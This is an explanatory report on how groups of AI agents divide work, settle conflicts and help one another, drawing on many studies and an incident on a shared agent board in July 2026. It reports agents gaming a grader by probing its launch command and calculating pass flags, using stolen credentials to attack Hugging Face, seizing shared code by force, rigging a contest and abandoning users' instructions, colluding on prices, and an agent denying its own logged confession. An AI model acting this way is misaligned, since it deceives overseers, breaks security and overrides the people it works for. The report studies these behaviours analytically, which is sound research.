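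Even the rise in cooperation is hard to interpret, because cooperation will increase no matter which agents survive if the model tends to add a little generosity whenever it writes a new strategy. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a comparison group without selection to its own experiment, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting.

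The clearest reports of improvement come from systems designed to let agents build on earlier work. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), models propose solutions, add them to a shared memory only if all the peers checking them approve, and then train on that memory. Mixed groups of models made cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks. MIT CSAIL's *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, which passes research findings from one agent to the next when a single agent would have run out of context. Engram outperformed earlier methods based on language models, including the single-agent system it was developed from.

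To attribute such gains to inheritance, researchers need to compare a chain of agents that pass on their notes with the same agents starting from scratch, at the same total budget. Two earlier experiments came close. Park and colleagues' packing teams beat independent agents, but the same agents worked throughout, so they didn't have to pass anything on to a new generation. Jha and colleagues' agents, which copied skill files, showed no reliable advantage at equal cost.

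Agents on the July board refined one technique without anyone having planned it. On July 9 an agent suggested leaving behind a script that would report to the board how the grading software ran. A few early attempts worked but revealed little, and interest faded. The coordinator that had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes later read the reports and assigned other agents to continue. On July 11, after many failures and with technical help from about half a dozen others, one agent's script returned part of the command that started the grader. Later agents used that information to target their own scripts more precisely. The technique improved because agents inherited the results of earlier attempts, but it improved by only a few steps over a few days.

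## How agents divide work and settle conflicts

A small organisation of agents produced the script that revealed part of the grading command on the July 2026 board. A coordinator revived the project, put other agents in charge of it, and left them to find volunteers. Organising takes steps and tokens that agents could use for the work itself. How many it takes depends mainly on how much the agents rely on each other's work.

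### Why dependence is costly

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner attributed process loss to group members combining their efforts badly or trying less hard than they would alone. In 1975 the software engineer Frederick Brooks made a more specific prediction, now known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project, and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

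A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 members and 3,160 for 80. Eight times as many members therefore make 70 times as many pairs that might need to agree on something. Suppose that a job takes 400 hours of work, and that every pair has to spend one hour making its parts fit together. Each member then spends n − 1 hours in such talks, and the group needs

400/n + (n − 1) hours.

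Ten members need 49 hours and 20 members need 39, but 80 members need 84, the same as five members. If the parts of the work did not depend on one another, 80 members would finish in five hours. Anthropic's 45-agent search for software flaws was closer to this independent case, because a flaw that one agent missed did not spoil another's findings. A coordinator can reduce the number of links in a group of 80 from 3,160 to 79, but then everything has to pass through one agent.

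Agents that write software often work on separate copies of a program and merge their changes later. If two of them have changed the same lines, the merge fails until someone resolves the conflict. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) explains that splitting a fixed task among more agents makes this worse because each agent's share gets smaller, but more agents need to work on the same files. The system it describes catches conflicts as soon as an agent writes to a file. Even so, allowing more agents raised the cost of 16 programming projects from $199 to $429, while the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

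Warnings about conflicting edits may come too late to help. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports scripted tests in which n agents rewrote the same file at once and produced n − 1 conflicts. A warning system made no difference because each warning arrived after the edit. Scheduling the edits beforehand prevented every conflict in groups of up to 32 agents.

But even with a schedule, agents can conflict if the work is divided badly. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a manager agent that assigned several of its eight agents different functions in the same file, so they made competing changes.

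Agents can also divide work without a manager by claiming tasks. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, gave agents a shared log of claimed tasks, and the proportion of work that repeated a teammate's fell from 78% to zero. But claiming tasks doesn't ensure that the finished parts fit together. *AgentRoom* (2026) found that a shared workspace could keep agents' files identical while the agents still disagreed about what they were building.

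### Two agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 652 programming tasks to measure how much worse agents perform when their work depends on each other's. Each task was to add two compatible features to the same program, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflicted. Two agents took one feature each, worked on separate copies, and could message each other at any time. They succeeded if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

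When two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each added one feature, they succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would occur even if larger groups coordinated equally well, because each agent brings another feature that can fail. If agents succeeded independently and at the same rate, the result for pairs would imply a rate of about 83% per agent, so three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The real groups did worse, which suggests that coordination also deteriorated.

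The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts in most models, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for pairs without one. The plans mostly settled which lines each agent would edit. In one failed task, two agents had divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

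Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent did not account for work its partner had announced. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a question unanswered. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy and had to rely on its report. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which an agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner went ahead anyway.

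In rare cases, pairs successfully divided roles or lines of code without being prompted. Both agents usually confirmed the arrangement, and they specified it precisely enough to leave little room for misunderstanding.

Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members. But they did not test human pairs, and Brooks's law predicts that people would also lose time on work this interdependent. The single agent had another advantage because it could read both requests from the start.

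Newer models still have the problem. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 155 tasks of two types. In complementary tasks, the agents' parts have to connect. If one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other's code expects a dictionary, the merge succeeds but the program fails. In contradictory tasks, both requests need the same piece of code, such as one position in a command, and somebody has to find a design that satisfies both. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final program satisfied both requests.

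| Arrangement | Contradictory, Claude Opus 4.8 | Complementary, Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open-weight models | Complementary, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One agent that can also run the tests | 98% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

The bottom row is similar to an independent-agents baseline, because the two agents work separately and software combines their results. Telling an agent that it had a partner made no significant difference, and adding a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but some read messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Agents that took turns on one copy succeeded on about half the tasks, but in a group of 100, each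 agent would have to wait for the other 99.

These rates apply to difficult cases, not ordinary programming. Among the contradictory tasks, Mediratta and colleagues kept only those in which merging two correct solutions produces a program that fails.

### Swarms that built a game

Anthropic tested much larger groups on a project with many dependent parts. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version.

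Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm merged, and how much agents worked on the same files. Its code-sharing score for an agent is the proportion of a file that others wrote, averaged over files, with more weight on files where the agent wrote a larger share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as swarms grew. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though its sharing score was still low in absolute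 terms.

Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together. This may be too harsh, because dividing a program into parts with few connections is a standard way to limit the overhead that Brooks described. Whether it worked here depends on how well the parts fitted together, which neither measure captures. All the games were poor. They ran too fast for people to play and had incomprehensible interfaces.

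The instructions divided some swarms into teams, such as programmers, artists and testers, and made one agent the chief executive in others. Neither structure made much difference. A formal hierarchy evidently cannot make up for missing skills, but Anthropic did not run a single agent on the same project for comparison, so it is unclear how much poor coordination hurt the swarms.

### Complementary roles without messages

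A group may need its members to behave differently even when they cannot discuss who does what. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies this with a guessing game. Each agent picks a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, and they don't know the others' guesses or the size of the group. If ten agents all guess 25 and the target is 300, the sum is 50 too low. If all ten then add 10, it is 50 too high. Some agents need to change their guesses while others keep theirs, and human groups manage this by settling into different roles.

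In 7,150 runs of a game with groups of GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so going from three members to 15 cut the odds by about 63%. Larger human groups also find the game harder.

Riedl then measured synergy, here meaning information that two agents' behaviour provides only in combination. Imagine a lamp that is on only when two switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch says nothing about the lamp, while knowing both settles the matter. In general, what two agents' present guesses reveal about their next ones divides into four parts:

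total = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy,

where redundancy is information that either agent's guess would provide.

Groups of ten agents showed synergy even with plain instructions. Giving each agent a personality made their roles more distinct. Adding a request to think about what others might do made the group's behaviour more coherent, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both different contributions and a common direction.

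*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes information decomposition as a way to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. The measure can detect complex dependence among agents, but a group with synergy can still do worse than one agent. Riedl used only one game and did not compare the groups with single agents.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

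The agents on the July 2026 board developed a rough chain of command, though no operator gave them roles. PHASEONE10841's successor decided early to delegate because too many agents were duplicating work. In one of its first assignments, it listed the parts of a system it would examine, suggested others for its partner, and asked the partner to avoid overlap. This kind of precise division worked for pairs in *CooperBench*.

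Wijk and colleagues estimate that, while the successor was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became busier. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It named "owners" for projects, who passed work on to others or recruited volunteers, sometimes under pressure. The project to learn how the grader ran had three owners, appointed one after another.

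The coordinators could not enforce their orders. Of the 100 agents analysed that joined during the busiest hour of the attack on Hugging Face, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining. Most seem to have chosen the work themselves after reading the board.

Agents also needed rules for shared files and equipment. They used "hold" to ask others to leave something alone and "veto" to block a proposed action. One team had placed a replacement program in a shared cache that only the cache's owner, agent B, was supposed to write to. The program disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a tested copy but hesitated to break the rule. It found that a teammate had waited a fixed time before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D installed the copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and posted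 that it was holding off its own writes and monitoring the target program.

In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. An agent that checks the board every five minutes has only about a 13% chance of looking during a 40-second window, so silence after such short notice is very weak evidence that the others agree.

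Some agents ignored holds. One agent found that, despite its hold, somebody had changed its team's files, so the next job would run the wrong program. Another treated the absence of a hold as permission to use stolen credentials. But agents sometimes obeyed vetoes of their own plans. One asked the board whether it could email a researcher, using credentials it had found, to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

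The agents began using cryptographic signatures in response to the impersonation on July 13. The agent CDA23, which was coordinating much of the remaining work, introduced them largely so that agents could prove who had issued a hold, a veto or an order to proceed. It sent 90 of the 429 signed messages that day. But a signature did not give its sender the right to command other agents.

### Who became a leader

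Leaders may emerge because they are more able, arrive first, or have more resources. The board's history is evidence against early arrival as the main reason. PHASEONE10841 founded the board and had a lead of about ten hours, yet it handed its work to a newcomer because the newcomer had a larger budget. The two had the same task and probably ran on the same model, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the handover.

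Achievement mattered more on July 11. The agent JAN183411 became an important coordinator of the attack after it gained much deeper access to Hugging Face's systems, though its large budget may also have contributed. Another agent made similarly important discoveries, finding both the exposed credentials and the first weakness, but Wijk and colleagues do not describe it as a coordinator. A third agent, MARB051, set up the place on the board where agents organised the attack.

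A large budget helps an agent lead partly by letting it keep posting and follow up on its assignments. Similarly, a 2020 study by Neil MacLaren and colleagues found that people who spoke more in small groups were more likely to emerge as leaders, even after accounting for intelligence and personality. Staying active also matters when others drop out. CDA23 was prominent on July 13, after all eleven of the attack's chief coordinators had stopped running.

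This evidence favours budget over early arrival as the explanation, but it comes from a few agents in a single incident. A proper test would vary budget, arrival time and model separately.

### When organising replaces the work

Agents with plenty of time and no clear measure of success can keep adding to a plan until it becomes unworkable, as happened in the AI Village. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day and grew to 27 running for eight. Kozobarich describes how the agents once considered what to do with a tool for asking people to carry out physical tasks. One suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and one agent was designing a flowchart for the data. Each addition made sense given the previous ones.

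Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents spent more time debating procedure than policy, and carried on even after they recognised the danger. Human committees do this too, but agents can produce rules and plans much faster.

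The Village agents also wrote guides for newcomers without telling them where to find the guides, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. Agents sometimes stopped work early because another agent said it was finishing for the day. Writing things down and matching each other's schedules usually help a group, but here they had little connection to the goal.

The agents could not always settle disputes by checking the record. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Another agent presented the logs, which showed the time of the message. Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

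These are one outsider's observations, not measurements, and such striking episodes may be unusual. Still, they suggest that agents do not learn to organise well just by working for longer.

### When goals are incompatible

Some conflicts have no division of work that satisfies everyone. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents worked on the same program, and each had instructions to move it to a different language. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

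The runs had four possible outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed to a settlement. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

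These final outcomes make some runs look more peaceful than they were. In several runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then gave back what it had taken. Anthropic therefore does not think more capable models are simply better at resolving conflicts, since they can also impose their will faster. It suspects success depends on whether a model considers how others will react. Agents often made peace after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised, undid the damage, and asked a human to step in.

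In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest, testing how well the program performed in each language. In one run, the agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers kept to the agreement and abandoned their own users' instructions. None of the users had agreed to let a contest decide the language.

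## Why agents help one another

In Anthropic's contest over programming languages, the losing agents gave up their assignments to honour an agreement. Some agents on the July 2026 board gave up more, ending their own runs so that others could learn from the result. These choices are puzzling because a group member can usually do better by using others' work without contributing.

### The free-rider problem

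Suppose each of five agents can spend one unit of its budget on a finding worth half a unit to every agent, itself included. If all five contribute, each receives 2.5 units, a net gain of 1.5. If only four contribute, the fifth receives 2 units and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, an agent gets back only half of its own contribution, so it does better by not contributing. But if no agent contributes, none gains. Economists call someone who takes without contributing a free-rider. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

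Biologists and economists have several explanations of why people and animals cooperate anyway. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread even if it harms the helper, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. It spreads when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Hamilton counted costs and benefits in offspring, so an act that costs the helper one offspring has to give a sibling more than two.

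Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient returns the favour later. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund added that someone else who has heard of the helper's good reputation can return the favour instead. Nowak pointed out in 2006 that simple models of these ideas share the form of Hamilton's rule. The chance of meeting again replaces relatedness in the model of reciprocity, and the chance that others know what the helper did replaces it in the model of reputation.

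People also punish free-riders. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2002 that people paid to punish them in groups whose members never met again, and that contributions were much higher when punishment was possible. This is itself puzzling, because each member would gain by leaving the punishing to someone else.

The implications of these theories for short-lived copies of one model depend on whether copies count as relatives. If they do, with a relatedness of r = 1, Hamilton's rule implies that a copy should help another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, and should prefer copies to other models. But the rule describes what natural selection favours over generations, and helping a copy doesn't produce more copies of the model, because the operator decides how many to run. The rule would fit agents only if training had given them a similar disposition, for instance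 by rewarding a model for the success of all its instances.

Reciprocity, reputation and punishment give an agent reason to keep others' goodwill only if it will interact with them again, which it can't do once its budget runs out. If these were the agents' main motives, they should have become less helpful as their budgets ran down.

### What agents on the July board gave up

On the July board, coordinators recruited agents with little budget left for the riskiest experiments, and many of those agents agreed.

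Most help required much less. One agent asked another for an attack method, and the second replied that it had none for that program but offered to review the first agent's work. Agents also protected newcomers. To pass its task, each agent had to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents had found a way to calculate their flags, but they imagined a strict grader and thought it would reject any agent whose record showed this. They called such an agent "poisoned" and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look.

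Explicit trades were rare. In one, two agents each wanted to keep a modified program in a shared cache, and agreed to restore each other's copy if it disappeared. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, such as agents urging others to do generally useful work while working only on their own tasks. Agents preferred work that helped their own tasks, though, and a small fraction stuck to those tasks throughout. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had finished using it, partly to avoid a rush of other agents.

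The experiments could end an agent's run. An agent called 53927 agreed to try a way of forcing its virtual computer to reset and promised to report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment. Other agents concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. On July 9, seven agents stopped running within five minutes while volunteers were testing a way to falsify their own records. No more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the tests were responsible.

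Some agents were reluctant to volunteer. An agent whose name began with EARLY still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run for an experiment on the grader. It worried that this was a bad trade, but after more urging it reasoned "own utility maybe already near zero" and agreed. KAM1196A promised to take part in a similar experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. It appears to have given in. Wijk and colleagues could not establish how either experiment ended.

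Agent 49903 made the opposite choice. It had first proposed leaving behind scripts that would report on the grader, and it prepared one for its own submission. It deleted the script minutes before submitting, after estimating that the script might have a 20% chance of ruining its task and that the possible benefit was much smaller.

In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) brought the sacrifices back into the news but contains no new cases. Its main example, an agent that others persuaded to give up its remaining running time, closely matches EARLY. The article adds three explanations that Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, presents as hypotheses. Models may give in to pressure because training makes them agreeable, they may imitate the solidarity in human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups of agents for shared success.

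The rough AI classification of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour also listed every reason detected for each agent, sometimes more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
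| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

The bottom row combines altruism with reciprocity, so fewer than 21 agents may have been motivated by altruism. Nearly every agent also hoped to gain something from the attack the table covers, so the table is poor evidence of why some agents made sacrifices.

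### When a sacrifice makes sense

Suppose that an agent has a 2% chance of completing its own task. By giving up that chance, it can run an experiment that raises the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The others gain

200 × 0.01 = 2

expected successes, while the agent loses 0.02. The group gains a hundred times what the agent gives up. But an agent that values only its own success still has no reason to do it, however many others would benefit.

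Now suppose the agent values another agent's success at a fraction r of its own. It should go ahead if r × 2 > 0.02, or r > 0.01. This condition looks like Hamilton's rule, except that r measures how much the agent cares about others instead of how closely they are related. If the agent had a 50% chance of completing its task, r would have to exceed 0.25. If the experiment also had only a one in ten chance of working, r would have to exceed 2.5, so the agent would have to care more about each of the others than about itself.

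A recruiter that looks for agents with little to lose can find volunteers even if agents care only slightly about one another. A dramatic sacrifice may therefore be weak evidence of altruism.

The agents on the July board probably got this calculation badly wrong. Wijk and colleagues think a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, because the strict grader was imaginary. An agent that ended its run without submitting that flag may have given up a near-certain pass to help others with a problem that did not exist.

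### Five possible motives

Much of the cooperation doesn't require agents to care about one another. They shared the goal of finding a general way past the grader, and posting a finding used little of an agent's budget. Another agent might improve the finding and post a version the first could use. This explanation fits the 97 agents that wanted information about the grader. But agents with a shared goal can still be tempted to leave the work to others, and the goal can't explain why an agent would end its run before it could use the result.

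What agents stood to lose helps explain who volunteered. EARLY and KAM1196A both believed that they were poisoned, while 49903 thought it had a good chance of passing and withdrew. Controlled tests also suggest that this matters. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models showed consideration for other AI models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8, which generally showed the most consideration, showed more when helping interfered less with its other aims. Still, an agent with nothing to lose needs some further reason to act.

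Agents may have helped one another because other agents asked them to. Developers train models to carry out requests, and Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. KAM1196A reasoned, "We should obey collective." This explanation fits the sacrifices agents made under pressure better than it fits the findings they posted without being asked. Agents also disobeyed one another fairly often, for example by changing files that others had asked them to leave alone.

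Training in teamwork would also explain the unrequested help. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) dates such training to May, when the first messages appeared. An agent with a trained habit of teamwork might join a group project without working out whether it would benefit, and Wijk and colleagues saw agents do this. Nobody has tested whether models without such training help less on the July tasks. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board are not a suitable comparison, because they probably had such training too.

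The agents may also have helped one another because they were copies. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. They could observe only behaviour, which may have had other causes, and they consider it unclear whether concern for other models drove the cooperation in July. The July evidence cannot show whether the agents favoured copies, because nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one model, so favouring copies would have looked much like helping everybody.

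The common goal probably accounts for most of the sharing. The sacrifices are easier to explain if the agents thought they had little to lose and training had also made them inclined to cooperate or comply. Researchers could test which inclination matters by telling some agents only that an experiment would help others, and explicitly asking the rest to run it.

### When agents' interests conflict

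On the July board, one agent's success didn't reduce another's. Agents are much less generous in games where helping lowers their own payoff. *CoopEval* (2026) had six models play one another in five games, most of them social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma. It then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Repetition has the same players meet again, reputation shows them a new partner's record, mediation lets them delegate their choice to a third party, and contracting lets them agree on payments that depend on what each does.

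Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives average results for four social dilemmas, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The right-hand column shows the results when models that earn more become more common in the population.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not given |
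| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | not given |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without an arrangement to encourage cooperation, only the oldest model, GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated. Repeated interaction helped a great deal, as theories of reciprocity predict. Reputation helped less, especially when the record was longer. In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the agents used them. Tewolde suggests that agents can easily see how a contract changes their payoffs but struggle to judge a stranger from its history. Other versions of each arrangement might rank differently.

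Knowing that a partner is similar can also make a selfish agent cooperate. Suppose that helping costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, and that both make the same choice with probability s. A player that helps can expect help in return with probability s, and one that refuses can expect it with probability 1 − s. If the player takes this connection into account, helping pays when

(2s − 1) × 3 > 1,

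or when s is above two-thirds. Here 2s − 1 takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity affects cooperation by giving nine models a similarity score before a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six models never cooperated at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Each cooperation rate is based on ten decisions.

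In their recorded reasoning, the models mostly considered their own payoffs and showed little concern for everyone's welfare, so cooperation between similar agents does not necessarily show that they care about each other. The cooperation was also poorly founded, since Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and it was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Reasoning about its own payoff might encourage an agent to share findings with its copies, but it gives the agent less reason to end its run, because it would miss any help that came later.

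Whether agents help one another can depend heavily on the goal they are given. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, had five small models earn energy by answering questions and spend it on every token they produced. An agent that ran out stopped until another donated energy to it. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, none donated in the main experiment. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

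This generosity probably hurt the group. Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which earned less than half the energy they used. When Hansen and colleagues made each token use the same amount of energy for all models, no agent ran out or donated, so the agents seem to have been rescuing others rather than sharing in general. The selfish agents were not especially destructive. They had a way to spoil jobs for everyone that took little energy, but they used it only four times.

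The blogger snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, ran a much smaller test inspired by the July incident. Five GPT-5.6 agents had to stay alive as long as possible by drawing tokens from a common pool. They raced to empty it, but later left one another notes about working together. In a second run, in which agents had to sign their messages, they discovered they could take tokens from one another by name. One took 1,750 tokens from an agent that had started with 2,000. We can't conclude that names caused the theft, because the two runs also differed in their starting budgets and message systems. Still, the test shows that agents can talk constantly about collaborating while competing for a scarce resource.

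Competing agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. In one Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

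Self-interest is enough to explain why agents help one another. Suppose that five sellers buy a product for 10 and sell it for 15 to 100 customers, so each earns 100 per round. A seller that undercuts the rest by one cent wins every customer and earns 499 in that round, but if the others then cut their prices to cost permanently, it earns nothing afterwards. Undercutting is therefore more profitable only when fewer than five rounds remain, counting the current one.

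Anthropic reports that agents colluded even without a private channel, by matching prices on a public list. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because full competition would also produce identical prices. The important measure is how far the prices stayed above cost.

Similarity does not always help copies cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

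Before 2026, researchers had already seen competing agents begin to cooperate. In *Shall We Team Up* (2024), Wu, Peng and colleagues placed language-model agents in three competitive situations, including a pricing game. The agents gradually began to cooperate without being told to, and the study found that this closely resembled human behaviour.

### Human-like totals, different individuals

A group of agents can cooperate about as much as a group of people even if its members make their decisions differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment using agents as the players. In each round, every player simultaneously played a prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours in a network. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 points. If only one defected, the defector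 earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. The instructions called the choices green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average for cooperation. Cooperation among its agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups. The table shows how often players cooperated on average and how much individuals differed (standard deviation, in percentage points).

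| Network | People, average | People, spread | Agents, average | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The averages are fairly close, but the people differed from one another much more than the agents did in three of the four cases. Even players with identical inclinations would differ a little by chance. If each cooperated at random 29.1% of the time over 50 rounds, the spread would be

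√(0.291 × 0.709 / 50) ≈ 6.4 percentage points,

which is almost as large as the agents' spread on the grid. In the uneven network, some of the agents' spread may come from their positions, since they had between two and 16 neighbours.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People and agents both based their choices on their own previous move and on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, but the agents' choices often depended on these more steeply. When an agent on the grid had just defected, the relationship was the reverse of the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made the group's behaviour more human-like in some respects, but did not correct these differences in how agents responded to neighbours.

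The totals are similar partly because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for its closeness to the human average. The nine models behaved very differently from one another, and the second-best match, a Qwen model, also showed too little variation between individuals.

Some people help in almost any circumstances and others hardly ever do, so a small change in incentives usually changes a human group's behavior gradually. If agents all have nearly the same inclination to help, the same change can affect most of them at once. This may be one reason the Hugging Face attack drew in almost the whole board so quickly.
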